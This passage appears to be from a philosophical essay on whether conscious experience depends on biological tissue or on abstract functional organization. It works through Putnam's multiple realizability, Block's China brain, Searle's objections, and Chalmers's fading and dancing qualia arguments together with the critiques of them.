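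Noë's view similarly implies that a differently built perceiver could have experiences like ours, and that these would be more alike the more closely its senses and movements matched ours. Critics accused him of "sensorimotor chauvinism" because he seemed to imply that only creatures built exactly like humans could see. He answered with Bach-y-Rita's device, which lets blind people perceive distant objects through vibrations on the skin. He thinks this counts as a kind of seeing to the extent that the vibrations change with movement as visual stimulation does. It falls short of normal vision because a small set of vibrators is much cruder than a retina.

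Both views further challenge the claim that running the right program on any machine is enough for experience. Noë argues that the brain's procedures may refer to parts of the body. To pick up a cup, a person may follow a rule like "reach where I'm looking now", which is useless without eyes and a hand, rather than calculate the cup's position in the room. Thompson and Cosmelli say that the artificial senses and limbs must be real, not virtual. A computer that simulated a brain inside a simulated body would not meet this condition, even if the simulation were perfect.

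A supporter of the six-step argument could include the body by changing the third step to say that the brain and body together determine the sensation. The remaining steps would concern a larger pattern, which might include hormones, immune signals and heart regulation as well as neural firing. That pattern would be harder to realize in other hardware, but the case for including the body doesn't show that it would be impossible.

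## From brain activity to an abstract pattern

The argument's fourth step is that only the pattern of the activity that determines a sensation matters, whether that activity is confined to the brain or includes the rest of the body. The experiments behind the earlier steps cannot establish this, because the cells that responded were always living neurons. The results fit both the view that the material is irrelevant and the view that the pattern must occur in living tissue. These views disagree only about cases in which something other than living tissue has the pattern, and no experiment has included such a case.

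The experiments show that people's sensations vary with how their neurons fire, but this doesn't favor the pattern over the tissue as the source of sensation. Two tunes on a piano differ because of which keys the pianist presses and when, but the piano still needs its strings to make any sound, and the same score sounds different on a harpsichord. Similarly, the pattern of firing might explain why one sensation is of light and another of touch, while the tissue explains why there is any sensation at all.

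Even an experiment on a silicon copy of a brain might not settle whether the hardware matters for sensation. Block points out in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) that experiments relating stimuli to reported sensations would have the same results on any system with our psychological organization, even one without qualia. If researchers applied a current to the copy's visual area, the copy would report seeing a flash of light, because its parts would drive its speech as neurons drive ours. The case that sensation depends on the abstract pattern therefore needs other support.

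### Pain in mammals, reptiles and octopuses

The best-known support is multiple realizability, the claim that very different physical systems can have the same kind of mental state. In *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967, Putnam (1975) uses it to argue against the theory that pain is a physical-chemical state of the brain.

Putnam accepts that pain might turn out to be a brain state, just as temperature turned out to be molecular energy even though people knew that stoves were hot long before they knew about molecules. But he thinks the theory is unlikely to be true, because it requires a physical-chemical state that occurs in a creature's brain when, and only when, the creature is in pain. The brains of mammals, reptiles and octopuses must all be capable of this state, and so must the brain of any extraterrestrial that feels pain. The brain of a creature that cannot feel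 pain must be incapable of it.

Such a state might exist. The eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved from different kinds of cells and ended up with almost identical structures, so perhaps evolution always arrives at the same physical basis for pain. But the theory also requires every other psychological state to have a single physical basis. If hunger, for example, has a different physical basis in octopuses and mammals, the theory is false. Putnam thinks it "overwhelmingly probable" that at least one psychological state differs in this way.

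He proposes instead that pain is a functional state, meaning a state that counts as pain because of how it relates to inputs, outputs and other states. Block explains the idea with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents and accepts nickels, worth five cents, and dimes, worth ten:

| Coin | Machine in state 1 | Machine in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel | gives nothing, goes to state 2 | gives a Coke, goes to state 1 |
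| Dime | gives a Coke, stays in state 1 | gives a Coke and a nickel, goes to state 1 |

State 2 could be a raised lever or an electric charge. It is state 2 because one nickel puts the machine into it and a second nickel then produces a drink.

The table for a creature that feels pain would be vastly larger, and Putnam allows it to contain probabilities instead of fixed results. He suggests that the creature must have something like preferences, be able to learn from experience, and have sensors that normally detect damage to its body. It is in pain when these sensors send signals that it strongly prefers to avoid. This definition doesn't mention neurons, so a Martian with the right silicon-based states could be in pain too, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

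Putnam's positive argument starts from how we recognize mental states in animals. We would not call an animal thirsty unless it tried to drink and stopped trying once it had drunk enough. If two animals behave alike in such ways, we have some reason to think their functional organization is similar, and a much weaker reason to think their brain chemistry is.

### Does an octopus's pain feel like ours?

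*Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness* objects that Putnam's argument is circular when applied to qualia, because it relies on behavior. To show that different brains can produce the same experience, we would have to know that an octopus's pain feels like a human's. Our evidence is that both states make the animal avoid harm, so they have the same function. But this is evidence that they feel the same only if function determines feeling, which the argument was supposed to show.

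This seems right. Putnam gives good reasons to think that a human and an octopus can both be in a state that plays the role of pain, but the fourth step also requires the two states to feel the same. Octopuses also have neurons, so at most they show that pain does not require a mammal's arrangement of living tissue, and it may still require living tissue of some kind.

Some evidence also suggests that the feeling of pain can occur without part of its usual role. Block cites reports that people who have had a frontal lobotomy, an operation on the front of the brain, typically still feel pain but are no longer bothered by it. They can tell that a pinprick is sharp but often have little desire to avoid it. Block suggests that an ordinary pain is a quale that plays a certain role, so a theory of the role alone would leave out the quale. A functionalist can reply that these patients still notice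 and report the pain, so much of the role remains. But then the part of the role that matters for the feeling cannot simply be the desire to make the pain stop.

### One pain at two grains

In *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, Bechtel and Mundale (1997) argue that multiple realizability looked plausible because philosophers described minds in less detail than brains. If hunger is whatever makes an animal look for food, humans and octopuses share it. But they look for different foods in different ways, so their hunger differs when described in more detail, just as their brains do.

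Neuroscientists, meanwhile, often describe brains coarsely. Korbinian Brodmann, who mapped the human cortex in the early twentieth century, compared 55 species of mammal and gave the same number to areas he thought corresponded across species. Researchers still rely on macaques to work out how human vision is organized. Bechtel and Mundale conclude that if we describe minds and brains at the same level of detail, we are unlikely to find one mental state with several physical bases, at least among living things. But their evidence comes mostly from mammals, so we can infer little from it about octopuses and nothing about silicon.

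The choice of grain also matters for the fourth step itself, because two systems can have the same pattern under one description and different patterns under another. Block offers a deliberately simple theory of pain as an example. Skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and makes a person say "ouch", and worry wrinkles the brow. To turn this into a functional definition, we remove the words "pain" and "worry" and keep the causal relations:

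> Someone is in pain if they are in a state that skin damage causes and that causes both an "ouch" and a second state, which causes a wrinkled brow.

It would be easy to build a machine with artificial skin, a movable brow, a recording of "ouch" and two internal states that fit this definition. At this level of detail, the machine has the same pattern as a person who has burned a hand, but hardly anyone would think it felt pain. An octopus would not fit the definition, because it has no brow and cannot say "ouch".

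Now suppose we describe the person neuron by neuron, as Chalmers usually does. The machine no longer has the same pattern, since it has only two internal states and the person has billions of interacting cells. But describing neurons may not be enough. Cao (2022) argues in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* that many kinds of brain activity matter besides the all-or-nothing electrical signals that neurons send. Nitric oxide, a gas, diffuses between cells and affects them. Cells called astrocytes help regulate the connections between neurons. ATP, which supplies cells with energy, also carries signals.

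If the pattern includes all of this, very few materials could have it. Campero and colleagues mention the extreme case of a perfect silicon duplicate of a human being, which in air like ours would breathe out silicon dioxide (sand). Perhaps only another living body can match a pattern that includes details like breathing out a gas. The fourth step might then be true, but the fifth, that other hardware could have the pattern, would be false.

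Cao still accepts the functionalist view that a mind depends on what its parts do, but thinks that what they do limits what they can be made of. A working bicycle chain, for example, couldn't be made of Swiss cheese. This is compatible with Chalmers's principle, which leaves open whether anything other than a brain can have a brain's organization.

Block calls a theory "liberal" if it attributes mental states to things that lack them, and "chauvinist" if it denies them to things that have them. He thinks functionalists risk both errors even in describing a system's inputs and outputs. If they describe outputs as movements of arms and legs, they exclude snakes. If they describe them only as "output 1" and "output 2", their theory could attribute mental states to an economy. Someone rich enough could arrange Bolivia's finances so that its credits and debits stood in the same relations as a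 person's inputs, mental states and outputs. Block assumes that such an economy would have no mental states.

The fourth step therefore needs a grain between these extremes. Chalmers chooses one fine enough to determine how the system would behave, which rules out the machine with the recorded "ouch". This is a sensible way to make his principle precise, but nobody has shown that a grain fine enough to determine behavior is also fine enough to capture what experience depends on.

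### A billion people with radios

Block's most famous counterexample is a body that looks human but has a hollow head. Signals from its sense organs switch on lights inside the head, and buttons there control its muscles. A card on the wall shows a letter. The head contains a crowd of little men, each following one rule, such as "if the card says G and light 17 is on, press button 191 and change the card to M". Together they carry out a table like the Coke machine's, but it describes a person.

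Block then replaces the little men with the population of China, about a billion people when he was writing. They communicate with the body by two-way radio, and satellites display the current letter. For an hour, this system has the functional organization the table describes. If someone burned its artificial hand, the hand would pull away and the body would scream. Block doubts that the system as a whole would feel anything, but a functionalist who accepts the table as a complete description has to say that it would.

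He answers several practical objections. The system would be very slow, but we can imagine meeting intelligent aliens so slow that we could follow their conversations only in time-lapse films. An hour is long enough, because a system's organization at a given moment depends on what it *would* do in response to every possible input, not on the inputs it actually receives. A flood on the Yangtze might stop the system from working, but a bomb would also stop a computer.

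The example's coarse grain is a bigger problem. The letter on the satellites represents the state of the entire system, so the system resembles the single eight-state part that could replace the three interacting parts of the earlier toy example. A billion people also could not carry out a very detailed table. Thirty neurons that can each be on or off have more than a billion possible combinations of states, and each combination would need at least one person. If the Chinese system has no experience, then a coarse functional organization is not enough for experience. This would not refute Chalmers, whose principle concerns something closer to the interactions of individual neurons. Block admits in a note that intuition "seems to founder" when each little man simulates one neuron.

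Chalmers also questions whether intuition is any guide here. A mass of 100 billion neurons can have experiences, even though that seems just as incredible as a well-organized population doing so.

Block anticipated this reply. He agrees that a "hunk of quivering gray stuff" seems no more likely to have qualia than a crowd of little men. But he says we know that we have both brains and qualia, so we know that brains can have qualia. We know nothing similar about the crowd, and we can explain its screams without qualia, since someone organized it to imitate a person.

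Block is right that our own case gives us a reason to think brains have experiences and no comparable reason to think crowds do. That leaves us without evidence that the crowd has experiences, but it isn't evidence that the crowd lacks them. Phillips (2022), reviewing the essay collection *Blockheads!*, asks why our own case should favor biology in particular. We also know that we are information-processing systems with qualia, and collections of elementary particles with qualia. Because we have all of these features, neither our own case nor the stimulation experiments show which one matters for experience.

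Phillips adds that, other things being equal, we should prefer the most general theory that fits the evidence, which would favor information processing over biology. That is a reason to take the fourth step seriously as a hypothesis, though a more general theory can also be wrong in more ways. Phillips also points out that Block is more cautious about the example than many philosophers who use it, and calls it "not an overwhelmingly powerful argument".

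Block himself accepts a kind of substrate independence at a very small scale. He imagines aliens smaller than an electron who build spaceships the size of our elementary particles and fly them so that they imitate the particles exactly. A human colonist eats food and breathes air made of this imitation matter until the colonist's body consists mostly of spaceships. Block thinks the colonist would feel pain as before, because the brain's chemistry would be unchanged. So whether he objects to crowds of tiny people inside a head depends on whether they preserve our psychology and the workings of our neurons, or only our behavior and a rough outline of our mental states.

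The same example counts against a rule that Putnam added to his theory to avoid treating a swarm of bees as a single creature in pain. Under this rule, nothing that feels pain can have parts that are themselves organized in the right way to feel pain. Applied in a natural way, the rule would imply that the colonist had stopped feeling pain.

### Pipes and valves

Searle's 1980 example of water pipes models the brain in finer detail than Block's original crowd. A man who knows no Chinese operates a system of pipes in which every connection corresponds to a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. When he receives a question in Chinese, he looks up in a program which valves to open and close, and eventually the right answer comes out. Searle says it is absurd to think that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese, because the man could memorize the whole system and imagine the water flowing,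 and he would still not understand a word. Searle concludes that the pipes copy the form of the brain's activity but lack the causal powers that produce understanding.

Searle's argument is about understanding, but Chalmers also treats the pipes as a possible counterexample for experience. They are probably not a functional isomorph of a brain, because the man causes most of the changes in the system. Neurons directly affect one another, whereas water in one pipe need not affect the next valve, since the man sets each valve according to the program. A closer match would be plumbing in which the pressure in each pipe opened and closed the valves of others, with no man involved. Chalmers says it is far from obvious why properly organized pipes could not have experiences. Many people will find it hard to believe that they could, but the man's ignorance of Chinese is not a reason to reject the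 idea when the system no longer includes him.

### Twins who see different colors

Even if every system with the right organization has some experience, its organization might not determine which experience it has. Block imagines identical twins, one of whom receives at birth lenses that swap red and green. Both grow up calling tomatoes red and grass green. At 21 they are functionally equivalent, but it is natural to think that tomatoes look to one twin the way grass looks to the other.

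Beliefs do not seem to allow this. If one person believed that a bridge was safe and a ladder was not, and another believed the reverse, we would expect them to behave differently in at least some situations. Block concludes from this contrast that functional organization determines beliefs in a way that it does not determine qualia.

The twins are a good counterexample to the idea that seeing red is just whatever state tomatoes cause and the word "red" expresses. But the lenses also change brain activity. When both twins look at a tomato, the twin with the lenses receives roughly the signals that the other would receive from grass, so the two are in different states, neuron by neuron. Their experiences differ along with their brain activity, as we would expect from the argument's third step.

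An example would threaten the fourth step only if two systems matched at a fine grain and still saw different colors. For instance, a silicon isomorph might see green whenever its human original saw red, even though every chip did exactly what the corresponding neuron did. Chalmers grants that such a scenario may refute the view that experiences are *identical* to functional states, but his principle concerns only what the laws of nature allow. No observation suggests that those laws allow such an isomorph. Nor does any observation rule it out, because the isomorph would describe its colors exactly as the original does.

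Chalmers concludes that arguments about absent and inverted qualia tend to end in a stand-off, with each side appealing to its own intuitions. He hopes to break the stand-off by considering what would happen if chips gradually replaced a person's neurons.

### Simulated storms and simulated sums

Searle also objects that a computer simulation of a rainstorm does not leave anyone wet, and a simulation of photosynthesis does not produce any sugar. He sees no reason to expect a simulation of a mind to produce a real one. If he is right, a computer could simulate every relevant detail of a brain's activity and still feel nothing.

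The usual reply is that some simulations do produce the real thing. If a phone simulates an old pocket calculator and someone types in 17 plus 25, the simulated calculator gives 42, and it has added the numbers just as the old one would have. Rain has to consist of water, but addition only requires that the right answer follow from the numbers, and many mechanisms can achieve that.

The storm is a good model for experience only if experience depends on particular materials or physical effects, and the calculator is a good model only if the pattern of processing is enough. Anyone who starts from either comparison has therefore already accepted or rejected the fourth step, so neither comparison settles the question by itself. Together, they let us restate it as whether experience is more like weather or more like arithmetic.

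Another possibility is that experience doesn't require living tissue, but running a program isn't enough to produce it. Similarly, an electronic thermostat can keep a room warm as well as one with a metal strip, but a simulated thermostat with no connection to a boiler can't. On this view, Searle's storm is a good objection to the claim that the right program always produces experience, but not to the claim that a machine with the right physical organization could have it.

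*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* defends a similar position. It accepts that a written description of a brain is not conscious, and that a device that copies only a brain's outward behavior may lack the internal mechanisms that matter. But it argues that calling something a simulation does not settle whether the physical machine has those mechanisms. To find out, we would have to know how the machine's parts affect one another and how they would respond to interference. Defenders of integrated information theory, who think experience depends on physical causal structure, would still deny that an ordinary computer passes such a test.

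*The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) challenges the comparison with arithmetic. It argues that whether a physical system is computing depends on how someone describes it. Voltages in a machine vary continuously, and someone has to decide which ranges count as which symbols. If only a being with experiences can do this, computation depends on experience and so cannot produce it.

This is persuasive about numerals, since lit segments on a screen mean 42 only to people who read them that way. It is less persuasive about causal organization, because the Coke machine will give a drink for two nickels even if nobody interprets its states, and Chalmers defines functional organization by dependencies of this kind. But someone still has to decide which dependencies to include, and Putnam concedes that everything is a probabilistic automaton under *some* description. A defender of the fourth step therefore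 has to explain why one description of the brain picks out the pattern that matters for experience, when many coarser and finer descriptions are also true of it.

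## Replacing neurons with chips one at a time

Crowds with radios and systems of water pipes are so unlike us that it is hard to know how far to trust our intuitions about them. Chalmers instead starts with a person who is plainly conscious and imagines changing the material of their brain a little at a time while keeping its organization the same. He uses this idea in two arguments for organizational invariance, his principle that systems with the same fine-grained functional organization have the same experiences.

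### Fading qualia

Chalmers imagines himself at a basketball game, watching players in bright red and yellow uniforms while his head throbs. Someone replaces one of his neurons with a silicon chip. Sensors on the chip pick up the electrical and chemical signals that would have reached the neuron, and the chip computes how the neuron would have responded. Other devices pass that response to the neighboring neurons in the form they normally receive. When a second chip replaces a neighboring neuron, the two chips can exchange digital signals directly. The patches of silicon grow until no neurons are left. If other brain cells contribute to the brain's organization, chips replace them too.

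Chalmers calls the final system Robot. It has the same functional organization as he does, so it cheers when he would cheer and complains of the same headache. Even if no chip could do everything a neuron does, the principle of organizational invariance would not be false, because it claims only that if a system has the same functional organization as a conscious one, it has the same experiences.

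The argument has the following steps:

1. Suppose that Robot has no experience.
2. Then, somewhere between Chalmers and Robot, experience either vanishes at a single replacement or fades gradually.
3. It is implausible that replacing one neuron would remove a whole field of vivid experience.
4. If experience fades, someone in the middle of the series has faint experiences but sincerely reports vivid ones.
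5. It is implausible that a rational, attentive person with no malfunction would be so wrong about their own experience.
6. So Robot probably does have experience.

Chalmers calls the person in the middle Joe. Where Chalmers sees bright red, Joe might see a tepid pink, and many shades that look different to Chalmers might look the same to Joe. The roar of the crowd might sound to him like a distant rumble. But Joe has the same organization as Chalmers, so he exclaims about the vivid uniforms and complains about the noise. If a belief is a state that plays a certain role in a person's thinking and behavior, Joe also believes what he says.

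When experience fades in ordinary life, as when someone is falling asleep, the person also functions differently and does not usually believe they are wide awake and having intense experiences. Joe's brain would still distinguish the subtlest shades of red, and he would still judge that he saw them all.

### Dancing qualia

The fading argument does not show that Robot's experiences are the same as Chalmers's. If Robot saw blue where Chalmers saw red, the systems in between might see various purples. They would be right that their experiences were intense, and right about which colors looked different from each other, so nobody would be badly mistaken. To rule out such a case, Chalmers uses a switch:

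1. Suppose that a silicon isomorph sees blue where Chalmers sees red.
2. Then, somewhere between them, two systems differ in at most a tenth of their parts but have noticeably different experiences.
3. Give one of these systems a backup circuit that copies the other's version of that tenth, with a switch to choose which circuit is in use.
4. Flipping the switch changes the person's experience.
5. The organization stays the same, so the person cannot notice or report any change.
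6. It is implausible that a rational person who was paying full attention would miss such a large change.
7. So the isomorph probably sees red.

The second premise follows from arithmetic. The systems with 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of their neurons replaced form a series with ten steps. Let *j* be the largest difference in color that a person could overlook. If every step changed the experience by *j* or less, the total change could be at most 10*j*. Red and blue differ by more than that, so at least one step must change the experience by more than *j*.

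This allows a very mild inversion, such as one between dark red and a slightly darker red, which might happen in ten unnoticeable steps. Chalmers replies that color experience probably depends on a small part of the brain, in which case a single switch could produce the whole inversion.

He keeps the replaced part small so that the same person is there before and after. If the switch replaced half the brain, it might create a new person, and nobody would expect a new person to notice a change.

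The fifth premise follows because the backup circuit sends the rest of the brain exactly the signals that the original circuit would have sent. The person's attention, thoughts and speech therefore continue as they would have if nobody had touched the switch. Someone could flip the switch back and forth, making red and blue "dance" before the person's eyes, and the person would calmly go on describing a red apple.

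The fading argument, if it works, shows that the isomorph has experience, and the dancing argument, if it works, shows that this experience is the same as the original's, apart from a few exceptions that Chalmers considers far-fetched. For example, a circuit that ran much faster than the brain could not take over from a neural one, so the dancing argument cannot rule out that speed alone inverts colors. It also cannot rule out that colors invert at the edge of vision, where the person is not paying attention, and flip back as soon as they look.

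Neither argument depends on silicon. Chalmers points out that tiny people could replace the neurons instead, which would eventually produce something like Block's crowd. The people could then take over one another's jobs, keeping written records of each neuron's state, until one person did all the work. If the records still had the right causal organization, the system as a whole would have Chalmers's experiences, though the person doing the work would not. Anyone who finds this incredible has a reason to re-examine the premises.

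### Could one neuron make the difference?

If experience vanished all at once, nobody would ever be wrong about their own experience. The person would be right until the replacement that ended it, after which there would be no one left to be mistaken. Chalmers therefore needs a separate reason to dismiss this possibility.

He argues that any point for the loss, such as 50% or 25% of the neurons, would be arbitrary. If one neuron made the difference, swapping it back and forth with its chip would switch a whole field of experience on and off. One could also replace that neuron in stages until exchanging a few molecules made the difference, and no known fundamental law of nature contains a jump like that.

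In *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, Aides objects that small changes often have abrupt effects. If someone cuts through a rope one fiber at a time, the rope eventually snaps and a vase hanging from it smashes. Chalmers replies to such examples that the underlying changes are still continuous, so there are always intermediate stages, such as the heights the vase passes through as it falls.

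Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, give a mathematical version of the objection. Mogensen reports their example, in which the vividness of experience, *H*, changes over time according to the equation

d*H*/d*t* = *LH* + *H*³ − *H*⁵

where *L* falls as fewer neurons are active. At *L* = 0, vividness can stay steady at 1. As *L* falls to −0.25, this steady level drops to about 0.71. If *L* falls any further, the only steady level left is 0, so a tiny change in the number of neurons makes the experience collapse completely.

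Mogensen objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think that experience follows an equation like this. He adds that vividness would still change continuously, and the equation doesn't determine whether the collapse would take a moment or a year. During the collapse, the person would have faint experiences and call them vivid, which is the same problem as in Joe's case.

Experience that blinks on and off may be less absurd than Chalmers suggests. Mogensen points out that some researchers take seriously the idea that ordinary consciousness comes in separate frames with gaps between them. We would not notice the gaps because we would not be conscious during them. Sudden loss therefore remains possible, but anyone who believes in it should explain why losing one particular neuron would matter so much.

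### Searle's trapped subject

Searle accepts that experience might fade, but denies that the person would have to be wrong about it. In a passage from his 1992 book that Chalmers quotes, a patient with a partly silicon brain knows they are losing their sight but cannot tell anyone. When doctors hold up a red object and ask what they see, the patient wants to cry out, "I'm going totally blind", but hears their own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me."

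Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could support this new belief. The remaining neurons are doing just what they would have done in a healthy brain, where they supported thoughts like "Nice basketball game". The chips can't support the belief either, on Searle's view, because silicon is the wrong material for a mind. The belief would therefore have to be independent of everything that happens in the brain, which only a very strong form of dualism allows.

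This seems right, at least as a reply to Searle. He holds that brain processes cause mental states, so he can't easily say that the patient feels something as dramatic as horror without any change in what the neurons do. He could say that the patient loses some beliefs without gaining new ones, but then the patient would not know about the blindness, and the scene depends on that knowledge.

*The Causal Topography of Cognition* (2012) makes a related objection to the dancing argument. It compares the switch to alternating between real planets and a computer program that calculates their orbits. Both have the same abstract organization, but only the planets move. Feeling might also differ between two circuits with the same organization, although only the person who has the feeling could "see" the difference. The objection is right that systems can share an organization without sharing every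 property. But if the person did see the difference, Chalmers could ask again which part of the brain was registering it. The objection works better if nobody notices the change, not even the person whose experience has changed.

### Why believe the person in the middle?

The best reply to the fading argument may therefore be to accept that Joe is wrong about his own experience. Chalmers considers this implausible because, in every case we know of, rational conscious beings can generally judge their experience accurately if they pay attention. Some people do misjudge their experience, such as those with Anton syndrome, who are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that these people are not fully rational, whereas Joe reasons as well as anyone.

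Block thinks something is wrong with Joe. According to Mogensen, Block argues in a 2023 book that the processes Joe uses to examine his own experience are misfiring completely, which is naturally described as a malfunction. Chalmers counts Joe as healthy because his organization is normal. But whether a normal organization is enough for a normal mind is what the argument is supposed to settle.

Schwitzgebel (2024) takes this further in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*. Chalmers's argument is meant to persuade people who doubt that Robot is conscious, so they don't already accept Robot's report that it sees vivid red. The set-up guarantees that Joe would give the same report whether his experience stayed the same, faded or disappeared, so his report is no evidence that it has stayed the same.

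We trust the original person and, at least at first, do not trust Robot. Schwitzgebel asks how we should treat the people in between. We could extend our trust down the series from the original person or our mistrust up from Robot, but the argument does not establish where to stop in either case.

He also explains why Joe's error should not surprise us. In a 2022 post with the same title, he imagines that the brain contains a module for introspection, the examination of one's own experience. The module queries other regions, and the region that normally produces the feeling of thirst sends back a signal that thirst is present. Chips designed to send the same signal then replace the neurons in that region, so introspection still leads to the conclusion that the person feels thirsty, even if the feeling is gone. Similarly, someone with excellent eyesight would call a red tree green if a hidden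 device turned all the light from it green.

Real introspection is surely messier than this, as Schwitzgebel says. But any process that relies on signals from the replaced neurons will receive the same signals it would have received without the replacement. Some philosophers think that genuine introspection cannot be wrong, because a judgment about an experience contains that experience. This view does not help Chalmers, since we could then ask whether Joe was introspecting or only doing something that looked the same from outside.

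Chalmers defends the accuracy of Joe's reports by appealing to a general link between having an experience and being able to judge it correctly. He applies this link to Joe and not to Robot because Joe is conscious. But all the evidence for the link comes from people whose brains are made of neurons. Applying it to Joe assumes that it still holds when half of those neurons have been replaced with chips, and someone who thinks the material matters has no reason to grant that.

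The argument still has some force. Schwitzgebel admits that the most elegant view is that the original person, Joe and Robot are all conscious and all right about their experiences. He also agrees with Chalmers's conclusion, but for a different reason. If the universe contains many intelligent species built in radically different ways, he thinks humans are unlikely to be among only a few made of material that can support consciousness. But Joe's story need not persuade people who suspect that nature is inelegant in this respect.

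### Experience that becomes indeterminate

Mogensen offers defenders of biological views a reply that starts from vagueness and does not require Joe to be wrong. Removing grains from a heap of sand one at a time eventually leaves something that is neither clearly a heap nor clearly not one. "Brain activity" is vague in the same way, because there is no exact number of active parts that have to be living cells.

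Suppose a vivid experience of a basketball game is a certain large-scale pattern of brain activity. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it gradually becomes less clear whether it is a pattern of *brain* activity. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace the bronze with gold bit by bit. At some point it is unclear whether it is still a bronze statue of Aristotle, but it never becomes a bronze statue of anyone else.

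On this view, Joe's experience doesn't fade, because he never sees tepid pink. It is indeterminate whether he has the original vivid experience, and he definitely has no other. If statements about borderline cases are neither true nor false, his experience doesn't suddenly disappear either, because it isn't true of any particular neuron that experience was present before its replacement and absent afterwards.

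Joe would still insist that he was definitely conscious. Mogensen replies that we have no clear examples of borderline consciousness, so we have never observed borderline subjects judging their own condition correctly. Chalmers finds it intuitive that consciousness has no borderline cases. But if consciousness is a kind of brain activity, and brain activity has vague boundaries, we should expect borderline cases. Assuming there are none comes close to assuming that biological views are false.

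Other philosophers think that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can discover. If they are right, experience disappears at one particular replacement. Mogensen tries to make this less strange with another comparison, in which someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" again and again, pressing more lightly with the pencil each time. The writing gets fainter, but the sentence keeps describing the socks as bright until there is no sentence left on the page. Similarly, the physical basis of an experience might decay while the experience continues to present the uniforms as bright red until it disappears. Unlike the other defenses of a sudden loss, this one offers an explanation for it.

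All of this assumes that the replacements are scattered around the brain. If the surgeon instead replaced all the neurons that carry visual information and no others, one might expect Joe to lose his sight but keep his experiences of sound, smell and pain. He would then be definitely conscious but fail to notice that he had gone blind, which is the kind of error that Mogensen wanted to avoid.

To rule this out, he relies on an assumption he calls neural holism, on which the brain activity that carries sound, for example, is conscious only as part of an overall pattern of brain activity that brings all the senses together. In Joe's case, that pattern includes the silicon visual area. If the pattern no longer counts as brain activity, Joe has no experience of any kind. If it is unclear whether the pattern counts, it is also unclear whether he hears the crowd.

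Ordinary blindness from brain damage is different because the remaining neurons form a new overall pattern that contains no visual information, so people who lose their sight this way can still hear and feel.

In his 2024 working paper, Mogensen calls the reliance on holism the "greatest weakness" of his reply and admits that he goes back and forth on whether he believes it. Holism is hard to accept because it implies that an operation on only the visual neurons could end a person's headache, even though every neuron involved in the headache was untouched and firing normally.

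But Chalmers cannot easily object, because he accepts a form of holism himself. Other people reject holism because they think activity in a small region at the back of the brain is enough for a visual experience. Such activity may not be available for the person to report, so on their view even people with nothing wrong with them can have experiences that they cannot judge correctly. That undermines the premise that Joe could not be mistaken. Mogensen allows that someone might find other grounds for rejecting holism, and claims only to have exposed weaknesses in the fading argument.

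### A change of experience and an experience of change

The dancing argument assumes that the person would notice their experience changing. Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998), in *Let's Dance!*, accuse Chalmers of confusing a change of experience with an experience of change. If one person sees red and another sees blue, their experiences differ, but neither experiences the difference.

Van Heuveln and colleagues describe a man called Bob, who has a silicon copy of his visual cortex and a switch between the two. CarboBob is Bob's body and brain with the original cortex connected, and SiliBob is the same body and brain with the silicon one. When someone flips the switch, CarboBob's red experience gives way to SiliBob's blue one. Chalmers's argument requires SiliBob to experience this as a change, and they say he never explains why SiliBob would.

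Van Heuveln and colleagues also argue that SiliBob would not notice any change in the apple's color. To notice a change, a person has to remember how the apple looked before. They say the brain rebuilds past experiences rather than storing them, partly with the same mechanisms that first produced them. SiliBob's silicon cortex would make the apple look blue to him and would also rebuild his memory of it, so he would remember it as always having looked blue.

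They support this with a variation in which the switch replaces Bob's whole brain, or even his whole body. A newly created SiliBob would be the same even if CarboBob had never existed, so he could hardly have access to CarboBob's experiences. This variation is less convincing, because Chalmers limits the switch to a tenth of the brain to avoid creating a new person.

The argument from memory is a serious problem for Chalmers, and it doesn't depend on replacing the whole brain. It gives an ordinary reason why a rational, attentive person would miss the change, because the switch also alters the memories they would compare with their present experience. This may be true even when we seem to see a change directly, as when a traffic light turns green, since that requires some trace of how the light looked a moment earlier, and the trace might depend on the same part of the cortex.

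Memory cannot explain Joe's mistake in the same way. If his memories had faded along with his perceptions, he would not notice any change. But he would still be wrong about his present experience, because he would claim to see differences between shades that looked the same to him. Van Heuveln and colleagues criticize only the dancing argument and leave open whether organizational invariance is true.

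### Do people notice large changes in what they see?

Psychologists have found that people often miss large changes in a scene, especially if something briefly interrupts their view. This effect, called change blindness, seems to undermine the premise that people notice when their experience changes significantly.

It is not clear that people's failure to notice some changes undermines Chalmers's argument. *What Panpsychists Should Reject* points out that people who miss a change of this kind could notice it if someone asked them to attend to the feature that was changing. Chalmers's premise already requires full attention. In his example, the person stares at the apple and concentrates on its color while someone flips the switch, and still cannot notice any change.

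When a person misses a change in a picture, their experience may not have changed. Frankish (2025) argues in *Consciousness is not what it seems* that we see fine detail and color only in a small area at the center of our gaze. Our eyes move quickly to pick up more when we need it, and because that detail is so readily available, we think we already see it. If so, the person may never have experienced the altered part of the picture in any detail. But then people are often wrong about how rich their own experience is, which weakens the premise that Joe could not be wrong about his.

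Schwitzgebel gives an example that does not depend on attention. Someone looks at a shade of maroon, blinks, and sees a slightly different shade without noticing, because they do not remember colors precisely enough. The change from red to blue is much larger, but he thinks the explanation could be similar, since the person has no concept or memory that could register the difference.

Change blindness impressed Chalmers enough that, according to *What Panpsychists Should Reject*, he conceded in a 2010 book that the dancing argument is "something less than a reductio". He had considered it the stronger of his two arguments in 1995, but he now prefers the fading one. In a later discussion, he said that someone with dancing qualia makes only a momentary error, which the massive switching in their brain might explain, whereas Joe, in the fading argument, makes a huge error that lasts as long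 as he remains in that state.

This change of mind matters because only the dancing argument supports the claim that Robot's red looks like Chalmers's red. If that argument is the weaker of the two, we have more reason to believe that a silicon isomorph would have some experience than that its experience would be the same as ours.

*What Panpsychists Should Reject* also suggests a version of the dancing case in which the error lasts. Suppose flipping the switch removes a terrible headache, and nobody flips it back. The person will go on complaining about a pain they no longer have. But here the experience is missing rather than altered, so the case does not restore the argument against inverted colors.

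### What an actual experiment would show

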